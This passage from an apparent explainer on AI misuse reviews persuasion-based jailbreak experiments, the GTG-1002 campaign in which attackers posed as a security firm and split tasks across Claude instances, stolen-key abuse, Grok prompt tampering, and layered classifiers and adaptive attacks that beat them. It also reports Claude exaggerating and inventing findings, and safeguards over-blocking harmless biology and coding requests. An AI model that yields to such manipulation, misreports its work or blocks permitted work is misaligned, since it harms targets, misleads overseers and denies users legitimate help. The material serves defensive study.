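The psychologist Robert Cialdini, known for seven principles of persuasion such as deferring to experts and returning favours, helped test them on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), ran 28,000 conversations in which the user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive prompt had a similar control version without the principle. To test authority, for example, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had said the model would help. In the control version, the user attributed the claim to someone who knew nothing about AI. The model complied in 72.0% of the persuasive conversations and 33.3% of the control conversations.

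*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each model how to make six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

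| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | GPT-4o mini, insult request | Three newer models, regulated substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's name | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Very little time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
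| Social proof | Others doing the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Commitment, the shortest form of gradual escalation, had the largest effect in both experiments. The rest of the ranking is less stable. Scarcity added 72 percentage points in the first experiment and only nine in the second, but the two experiments used different models, requests and prompt wording. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking of the principles.

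In the control prompts for the insult, the request was the same each time, but compliance ranged from 2% to 90% depending on the supposedly neutral text around it. Wording that was not meant to persuade therefore changed compliance about as much as the strongest persuasion principle did.

The 16-point rise in the second experiment also depends on how the researchers chose the substances. After a pilot, they kept only those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which left room for persuasion to make a difference. The result is weak evidence about whether persuasion works on a request that a model otherwise refuses every time.

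### One technique that works on some models and backfires on others

The three models in the 2026 experiment were among their developers' smaller ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, September 2026) includes larger models but tests only one technique, "door in the face", in which someone makes an excessive request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. The excessive version demanded a full ranking, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct and an insult for anyone who disagreed.

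Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when Jordan asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. The technique reduced compliance in GPT-5.6 Sol, from 58.8% to 43.3%, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 24.7% to 1.7%. It also reduced compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models on which the principles had worked in the other experiment.

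These were requests for opinions, so the gains on Opus 5 are not evidence of a jailbreak. Jordan also used requests that the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant with these, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Changing what the request asked for had a much larger effect. When Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable content to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on every try. However, an explanation is of little use to someone who wants the instructions.

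### Is the model persuaded?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without needing human understanding. They think training is the most likely cause. In human writing, people often defer to experts, keep their commitments and treat family more leniently than strangers, and a model that learns to predict the text learns these patterns. Later training may strengthen them, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer polite and cooperative ones. The researchers say they don't know whether this explanation is right.

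Persuasion ordinarily involves giving someone a reason, and some of the prompts offered a reason of sorts. An expert's endorsement of a request, if real, could bear on whether the request is safe. But in the reciprocity test, compliance rose from 24% when the user had photographed some notes for the model to 31% when the user had copied them out by hand, though the extra effort has no bearing on whether the next answer is dangerous. That looks more like responding to a social cue than weighing a reason, although people respond to such cues too.

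The door-in-the-face results make it harder to say that models simply inherit human psychology. In people, the technique has a small but reliable positive effect. All nine models presumably learned from similar human writing, yet the technique had the opposite effect on some of them, so differences in later training probably also matter. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it has just stated. A model that has refused to declare an objective ranking can still give a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write some code also covers a smaller piece of that code. This explanation is based only on the models' behaviour, not on their internal workings.

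The distinction affects which defenses might help a developer. If a model were weighing reasons, more careful reasoning should protect it. Reasoning may have helped somewhat, since the newer models sometimes identified the tactic, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". But they still complied more often than they did with the control prompts. A developer can use an output classifier without settling the question, as with role play.

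### A false security firm

In some fields, the same answer can be harmful or useful depending on who receives it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that depended on this. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state, but The Record notes that Anthropic did not explain why.

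Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Security firms attack their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, so the story explained nearly everything the operators later requested.

The attackers also built software that divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One instance might scan a network for services, while another might test whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instance doing it could not see the wider plan. The false identity gave Claude an innocent explanation for the work, and splitting up the tasks hid much of the evidence against it. Anthropic does not measure how much each tactic contributed, so we can't tell from this case whether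 either would have been enough alone.

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. They had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

The scale and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded.

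### Why the request is often not enough

Dual-use work serves both attackers and defenders. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, can send the same requests as a thief, so Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block some legitimate work.

Data on banned accounts show how hard it can be to judge someone by the kind of help they request. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the apparent threat from the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 received the maximum score. It used 30 recognised attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users used more. GTG-1002 stood out mainly because its software linked the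 techniques into one largely automatic operation.

Some requests are more informative. The 54 users who had a model help them move from one compromised computer to others in the same network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But Anthropic had already judged the people behind all 832 accounts to be malicious. Without a comparison group of honest security professionals, who perform many of the same actions, the data can't show how well any request separates attackers from defenders.

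### What an identity check can establish

A developer can look for evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic now sends higher-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets network defenders keep using its models for that work. A trusted-access programme like this gives approved users capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else, so the developer can set stricter limits for the public without stopping legitimate security work entirely.

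A developer could try to confirm a self-described penetration tester's name, job and permission to attack a particular network. An identity document confirms only the name, and a call to the employer might confirm the job. Permission makes the test lawful, but it is the hardest to check because it comes from the network's owner and changes with every contract. For GTG-1002's story to be true, about 30 organisations would have had to give permission.

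People with genuine credentials can also misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job at another. In another case, an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. A programme that vetted users only by experience or past rewards might well have approved both the former intern and the attacker.

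Criminals can also defeat identity checks. Anthropic found one group automatically creating verified accounts at currency exchanges and online marketplaces. The group sent victims to copies of verification websites, which passed everything on to the genuine service. When a victim completed the real identity check, the group took over the verified session. An AI developer that relied on similar checks could have the same problem, although the checks in this case were not run by AI developers.

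Verification also burdens honest users, who have to wait for approval and hand over personal documents that the developer must then protect. Employees of established firms will probably find it easier to qualify than students or independent researchers, who may have nobody to vouch for them. Once a programme gives its members extra capabilities, their accounts become more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

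### Users and approvers who do the attacker's work

In the freight example, a caller claiming to be from technical support could ask the clerk to paste a block of text into the assistant to "fix" a fault. The text would then arrive as the clerk's own message. Ranking sources so that a haulier's document has no authority would not help much, because the model cannot reliably distinguish the clerk's words from somebody else's. A defence like CaMeL would not help either if the assistant treated the pasted text as the clerk's request and planned its actions from it.

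In "ClickFix" attacks, criminals use a fake error message or security check to persuade people to copy a command and run it on their own computers or phones. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian intelligence used such lures against hotel guests. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, where the lures delivered malicious software. The case shows that people can be persuaded to enter an attacker's instructions, but because the targets were phones and laptops, it does not show how often this would work with an AI assistant.

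Approval screens have a similar weakness. GTG-20006 also used a form of phishing in which the attacker starts signing in to the victim's account and tricks the victim into approving the sign-in on the real page. The page works as designed, but the victim does not understand what they are approving. In its campaign against email accounts, the group obtained messages from at least eight organisations.

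No deception is necessary if the approver has stopped reading. Someone who confirms forty actions a day will see about 10,000 in a working year, and if nearly all of them are harmless, there is little to reward careful reading. This is approval fatigue. Its effect on protection is easy to write down:

share of harmful actions stopped = share of screens read carefully × share of harmful actions recognised on a careful reading

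If an approver reads one screen in five and recognises nine in ten harmful actions on the screens they read, the approval step stops only 18% of harmful actions. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the approver is equally likely to read harmful and harmless screens. A strange address might prompt the approver to read a harmful screen, but an attacker can also wait until the approver is busy and less likely to read it.

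Agents make the problem worse because they do more between approvals. In one sequence from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Honest companies want a similar ratio, since an agent saves time only if checking its work is quicker than doing it. The approver therefore has to judge hours of activity from a short summary that the agent may have written.

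### Stolen and resold accounts

A thief with a working account doesn't need to persuade anyone. Many attackers look for API keys, which are passwords that let a program use the model at a customer's expense. Customers often leave these keys in published code or mobile apps by mistake, and criminals search for them automatically.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in a month-long campaign run entirely on stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. Stolen keys give an attacker free computing and help hide the attacker's identity, because the developer's records point to the legitimate customer. They also weaken any safeguard that depends on a customer's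 good reputation. Cancelling a stolen key may interrupt the legitimate customer's business.

Resale puts a third party between the developer and the user. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Closing an account does little if the attacker has others. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Developers can link accounts by their behaviour, as Anthropic does, but many honest customers also use a model in similar ways, so the method has to allow for coincidental matches.

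Techniques also spread between people. According to Anthropic, the way of working it described in the GTG-1002 case has since appeared among every class of attacker it investigated. Publicly available software reproduces much of what that group had to build, and one person who ran an influence operation was preparing a course to teach the method to others. These cases concern ways of organising misuse more than the wording of jailbreaks, but in both, many people can repeat the work once one skilled person has done the difficult part and shared it.

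### A change from inside the company

An insider can get around a model's safeguards by editing its instructions. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The company said the change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and broke xAI's internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

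xAI already required reviews of prompt changes, but said somebody had circumvented the process. It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and IT-Online reports that the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine each change. Publication helps outsiders notice a strange instruction, as long as the published prompt is the one Grok uses.

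This is the company's own account of an embarrassing failure. Neowin points out that xAI did not disclose who made the change, so the motive is also unknown. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are accurate, whatever xAI did after February did not prevent another unauthorised change three months later.

Training Grok to resist hostile users would not have helped, because the instruction was in the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages. The relevant safeguards are those that software companies use for other sensitive changes. The system blocks each edit until a second person approves it, and records who made it. A manager who can switch off the second approval can still get around these safeguards, so the record should be kept where that manager can't alter it.

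### Why there are few numbers about people

The experiments compare tens of thousands of conversations with and without a persuasion technique. The evidence on stolen accounts and insiders comes mostly from incidents that a company noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such incidents, because failed attempts and undetected successes are missing.

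Even trends are uncertain. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

Benchmark designers have good reasons to leave out staff, login pages and help desks. MLCommons, for example, excludes attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people. A laboratory can try the same trick on a model in 500 fresh conversations, but it can't get a fresh response from a clerk who has already seen it. Testing people also requires deceiving them without harming them, and the result will depend on their training, workload and manager's expectations. Researchers who test a model usually have their own valid account, so their tests don't cover the login page or the help desk. The developer that pays for the test may also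 have no right to experiment on its customers' staff.

A company can still test its own staff. Many employers already send fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and the freight company could test approvals in the same way. It could occasionally ask clerks to approve an email to an unknown outside address, block the email either way, and count how many clerks approved it.

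## Do several layers of defence add up?

Each defence covers only some of the ways into a system, so developers usually combine several and hope that one will stop an attack that gets past another. Security engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks, and on whether an attack has to pass through all of them.

### What each layer covers

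A hosted assistant like the freight company's may have six layers. One is account action, where the developer restricts or closes an account it believes somebody is misusing.

| Layer | Surfaces it helps protect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Input; system, if the model has learned to ignore orders in documents | The model surface, because fine-tuning can remove refusals; stolen accounts |
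| Input classifier | Input | The model surface; documents that arrive after the check; stolen accounts |
| Output classifier | Input; model, on hosted services | Downloaded copies; tool calls, unless it checks them; stolen accounts |
| Access controls | Human-social; system, where they limit files and tools | The input surface, because an approved user can type anything; downloaded copies |
| Account action | Human-social and input, once someone notices misuse | Harm already done; downloaded copies; the attacker's other accounts |
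| Later monitoring | Input, system and human-social, after the event | Harm already done; downloaded copies |

If a thief logs in as the clerk and asks for last year's prices, the request looks harmless. Both classifiers will pass it and the model will answer it, as they should for the real clerk. All three layers will fail against this attack every time, and adding another classifier wouldn't change that.

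Published research on defences concentrates on some of these layers. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five kinds: filters on the input, safety instructions in the system prompt, further training, interventions while the model generates text, and filters on the output. All five act on text or on the model, so none would stop the thief.

### How misses multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

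0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an average of one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same attacks defeat every layer, 100 in 1,000 get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. Write F₁ for the event that layer 1 fails to stop an attack, F₂ for the same event at layer 2, and so on. The vertical bar means "given that". For n layers,

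P(all fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₙ | F₁, …, Fₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is a layer's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten the layers before it. Those attacks are often better disguised, so this rate can be much higher than the layer's miss rate on attacks in general. If the three rates are 10%, 50% and 80%, then 4% of attacks get through. A tester who measured each layer separately might still find that each missed 10%, and multiplying those rates would give a prediction of 0.1%, one fortieth of the actual rate.

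Dependence between the layers can also help the defender. If each layer tends to stop the attacks that the others miss, fewer than 0.1% of attacks may get through.

### False alarms add up too

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it pass. With n independent layers that each wrongly block a share f of harmless requests, the total is

share wrongly blocked = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each layer blocks 1% of harmless requests, three layers block about 3% and ten layers block 9.6%. If the freight company's staff send 2,000 harmless requests a day, three layers would block about 59 of them, compared with 20 for one layer.

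When all the layers flag the same harmless requests, the combined false-alarm rate stays close to f, the rate for a single layer. Similar layers can therefore add few false alarms but also little protection, because they flag mostly the same requests. A low combined false-alarm rate isn't enough to show that a set of layers is well designed.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers put an input classifier and an output classifier around a model that already has safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not get help with. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests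 and answers. Software translates the examples, rewords them and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high. A user could try to get an answer past the output classifier by having the model write it in code. To cover this weakness, the researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

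To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered all ten.

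One report had looked like a completely successful jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software kept sending up to 128 tokens afterwards.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. The thousands of hours of human testing had been on the prototype, not this version. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% for the safety-trained model alone to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

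People eventually did better against the classifiers. The Decoder reports that one participant in a public challenge in February 2025 passed all eight levels within six days, by which time participants had sent about 300,000 messages. At that point nobody had found a single technique that solved every level, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

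Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the human testers' prompts against the model, adding one layer at a time. The final column below shows each success rate divided by the one above it, which approximates the conditional rates in the formula.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeed | Share that the added layer let through |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% | |
| Safety training | 14% | 88% |
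| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 25% |

Unsurprisingly, safety training did little here, since the testers had written these prompts for a model that already had it. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed, so the two don't fail on all the same attacks. Checking whether they fail independently would also require the output classifier's miss rate on the whole sample.

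Attacks on the safety-trained model succeeded 14% of the time in this comparison and 86% of the time in the automated test because the attacks were different. For the automated test, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Most of the human testers' prompts failed even on such a model, probably because the testers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

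### A cheaper successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in the original pair of classifiers, which was that neither could combine evidence from the prompt and the response. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, so that the input classifier detected nothing suspicious in any one place. The attacker could also have the model use innocent words for dangerous things, which got the response past the output classifier because it checked the response without the prompt.

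Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question as the model writes. This cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap detector that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the lightweight detector is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the protected model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The model calculates this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

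This arrangement has the opposite effect, reducing false refusals but letting more attacks through. The system blocks a harmless request only if both the probe and the classifier flag it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. That would be far too high a refusal rate, but the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. However, an attack that the probe doesn't pass on never reaches the classifier, so the misses add up. If the probe missed 2% of attacks and the classifier missed 2% of the rest, about 4% would get through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore need a probe that flags requests readily.

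The table compares the four designs tested. A "serious" vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
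| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

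The saving in compute is large and convincing. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the discoveries as independent, which probably understates that chance. The protected model also changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

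The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

### Blocking harmless work on purpose

Developers tend to add layers as their models become more capable. The members of the industry body behind Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) have all published frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and call for extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows what such safeguards can cost honest users. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

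| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
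| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Even the prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers much more than defenders. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so even thorough cyber rules miss many scams.

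The safety margin consists of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, including much of the low-risk category. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the margin also weakens jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary reaches only the margin, where most requests are harmless. This reasoning works for attacks that make a request look slightly less dangerous. It is less reassuring for an attack that makes a dangerous request look like ordinary debugging, because the classifiers may not place that request in the margin.

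After a false alarm on Fable 5, the user usually still gets an answer. At launch, the system passed blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% for the 2026 classifiers, but the Fable 5 figure counts whole sessions, covers more subjects and includes correctly blocked requests.

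Some users found the margin too wide. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions to release the model sooner for other work. In August it rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, these changes cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%.

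Its cyber safeguards had instead become stricter in June, after a reported bypass that led to the model's temporary suspension. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Approved users meet fewer of these layers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered only to selected partners. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is also limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For these users, Anthropic relies more on access controls and less on classifiers, so someone who stole a partner's account would have fewer layers to get past. Later monitoring still applies. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from both models for 30 days to help it deal with malicious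 use.

### Do similar layers share blind spots?

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that are also Claude models, trained on examples that a language model wrote. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to transfer between similar models. If they transfer between the model and its classifiers, the share of attacks that gets through would be closer to the 10% in the earlier example than to the 0.1%.

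Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this worry when they compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Two external classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a smaller internal model, tended to rate the same exchanges as suspicious, and combining them improved security only modestly. The probe's ratings overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's, and combining those two gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair.

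The probe came from the same company as the external classifiers and was trained on much the same examples. But it used a different kind of evidence, which suggests that a developer may gain more from a new method of detection than from another model that reads the same text. However, the test used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the combination, and the researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same data they used to score it. Overlap across all 7,000 exchanges is also weak evidence about the few attacks that are hardest to detect.

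Even layers that overlap heavily can be worth having. If everything else stays the same, adding a check doesn't let more attacks through, and it gives the attacker another condition to meet. Meeting that condition can make the model's answer worse, even if the attack gets past every layer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% in normal use, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the disguises that had beaten the original classifiers. However, the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that attackers can find disguises that harm the answers less.

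Researchers have repeatedly defeated layered defences by getting past one layer at a time, and an attacker who can keep trying may be able to do the same. Cunningham and colleagues recommend checking questions and answers together and combining detectors that make different mistakes. For future systems, they suggest training the protected model to resist requests to disguise its answers, letting the classifiers' signals influence what the model writes, and using automated attacks to produce better training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that their own system kept sending text it had already flagged, so they add that testers should attack the software connecting the layers as well as the classifiers.

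The freight company can't retrain the developer's classifiers, but it can add a layer that doesn't depend on reading text, such as ordinary code that lets the assistant email only the company's own staff.

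## How can one measure whether a defence holds?

Testers usually measure a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. The resulting attack success rate depends on the defence, but also on which requests the testers chose, how they judged the answers, how many attempts they allowed and how much effort they put into each one.

### Four choices behind one number

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the network and security company Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. In the conversations, the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single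 prompts but had the lowest rate in conversation, about 8%. The ranking of the models therefore depends on which test is used.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Attacks in conversation succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but turning on its reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. A buyer who looks up "Grok 4.1 Fast" in a table of scores needs to know which mode the testers used.

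The requests and attacks in a test can also change from one edition to the next. In *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a ranking by the security vendor F5 in which higher scores are better, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73 between editions. The fall could come from a change in the model, the test or both, and one can't tell which from the score alone.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on what counts as a success. A judge that accepts any answer without a refusal will produce a higher rate than one that requires usable detail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic judges are also machine-learning models, so an attack can fool the judge without producing anything harmful. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

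### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker usually needs only one success, and the chance of getting it is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that all k = 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%. The attacker therefore has about a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 attempts, and reaching 95% takes 299.

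A low success rate for a single attempt can be misleading. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan gives the chance of a break within one attempt as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. By the formula, those chances would rise to about 76% and 99.7% after 100 independent attempts, so a patient attacker would probably get through on either model.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. It is too high when a few requests account for most of the successes. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time on one request in ten and never work on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request has only about a 10% chance of success, which is roughly the chance that the request is one of the vulnerable ones.

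The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from their failures. A more general version gives every attempt its own probability:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here p₂ is the chance that the second attempt works given that the first failed, and so on. A skilled attacker's chances may rise with each refusal, but they fall to zero if the developer closes the account after the tenth attempt and the attacker has no other. Measuring success after one, ten and a hundred attempts is safer than calculating the later figures from the first.

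### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence that stops old attacks may not stop an attacker who knows how it works. But researchers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general attack program that they haven't adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

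| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
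| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case; 95% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as a retrieved document, so that the model won't follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, Meta's version of SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker had more freedom. MetaSecAlign was the only added defence that measurably improved security in the *INFUSE* experiments, so a defence that helps in one test can fail in another.

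Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret helped a little, but not enough to rely on. MELON runs an agent a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request can't have caused them. Adapted attacks worked 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

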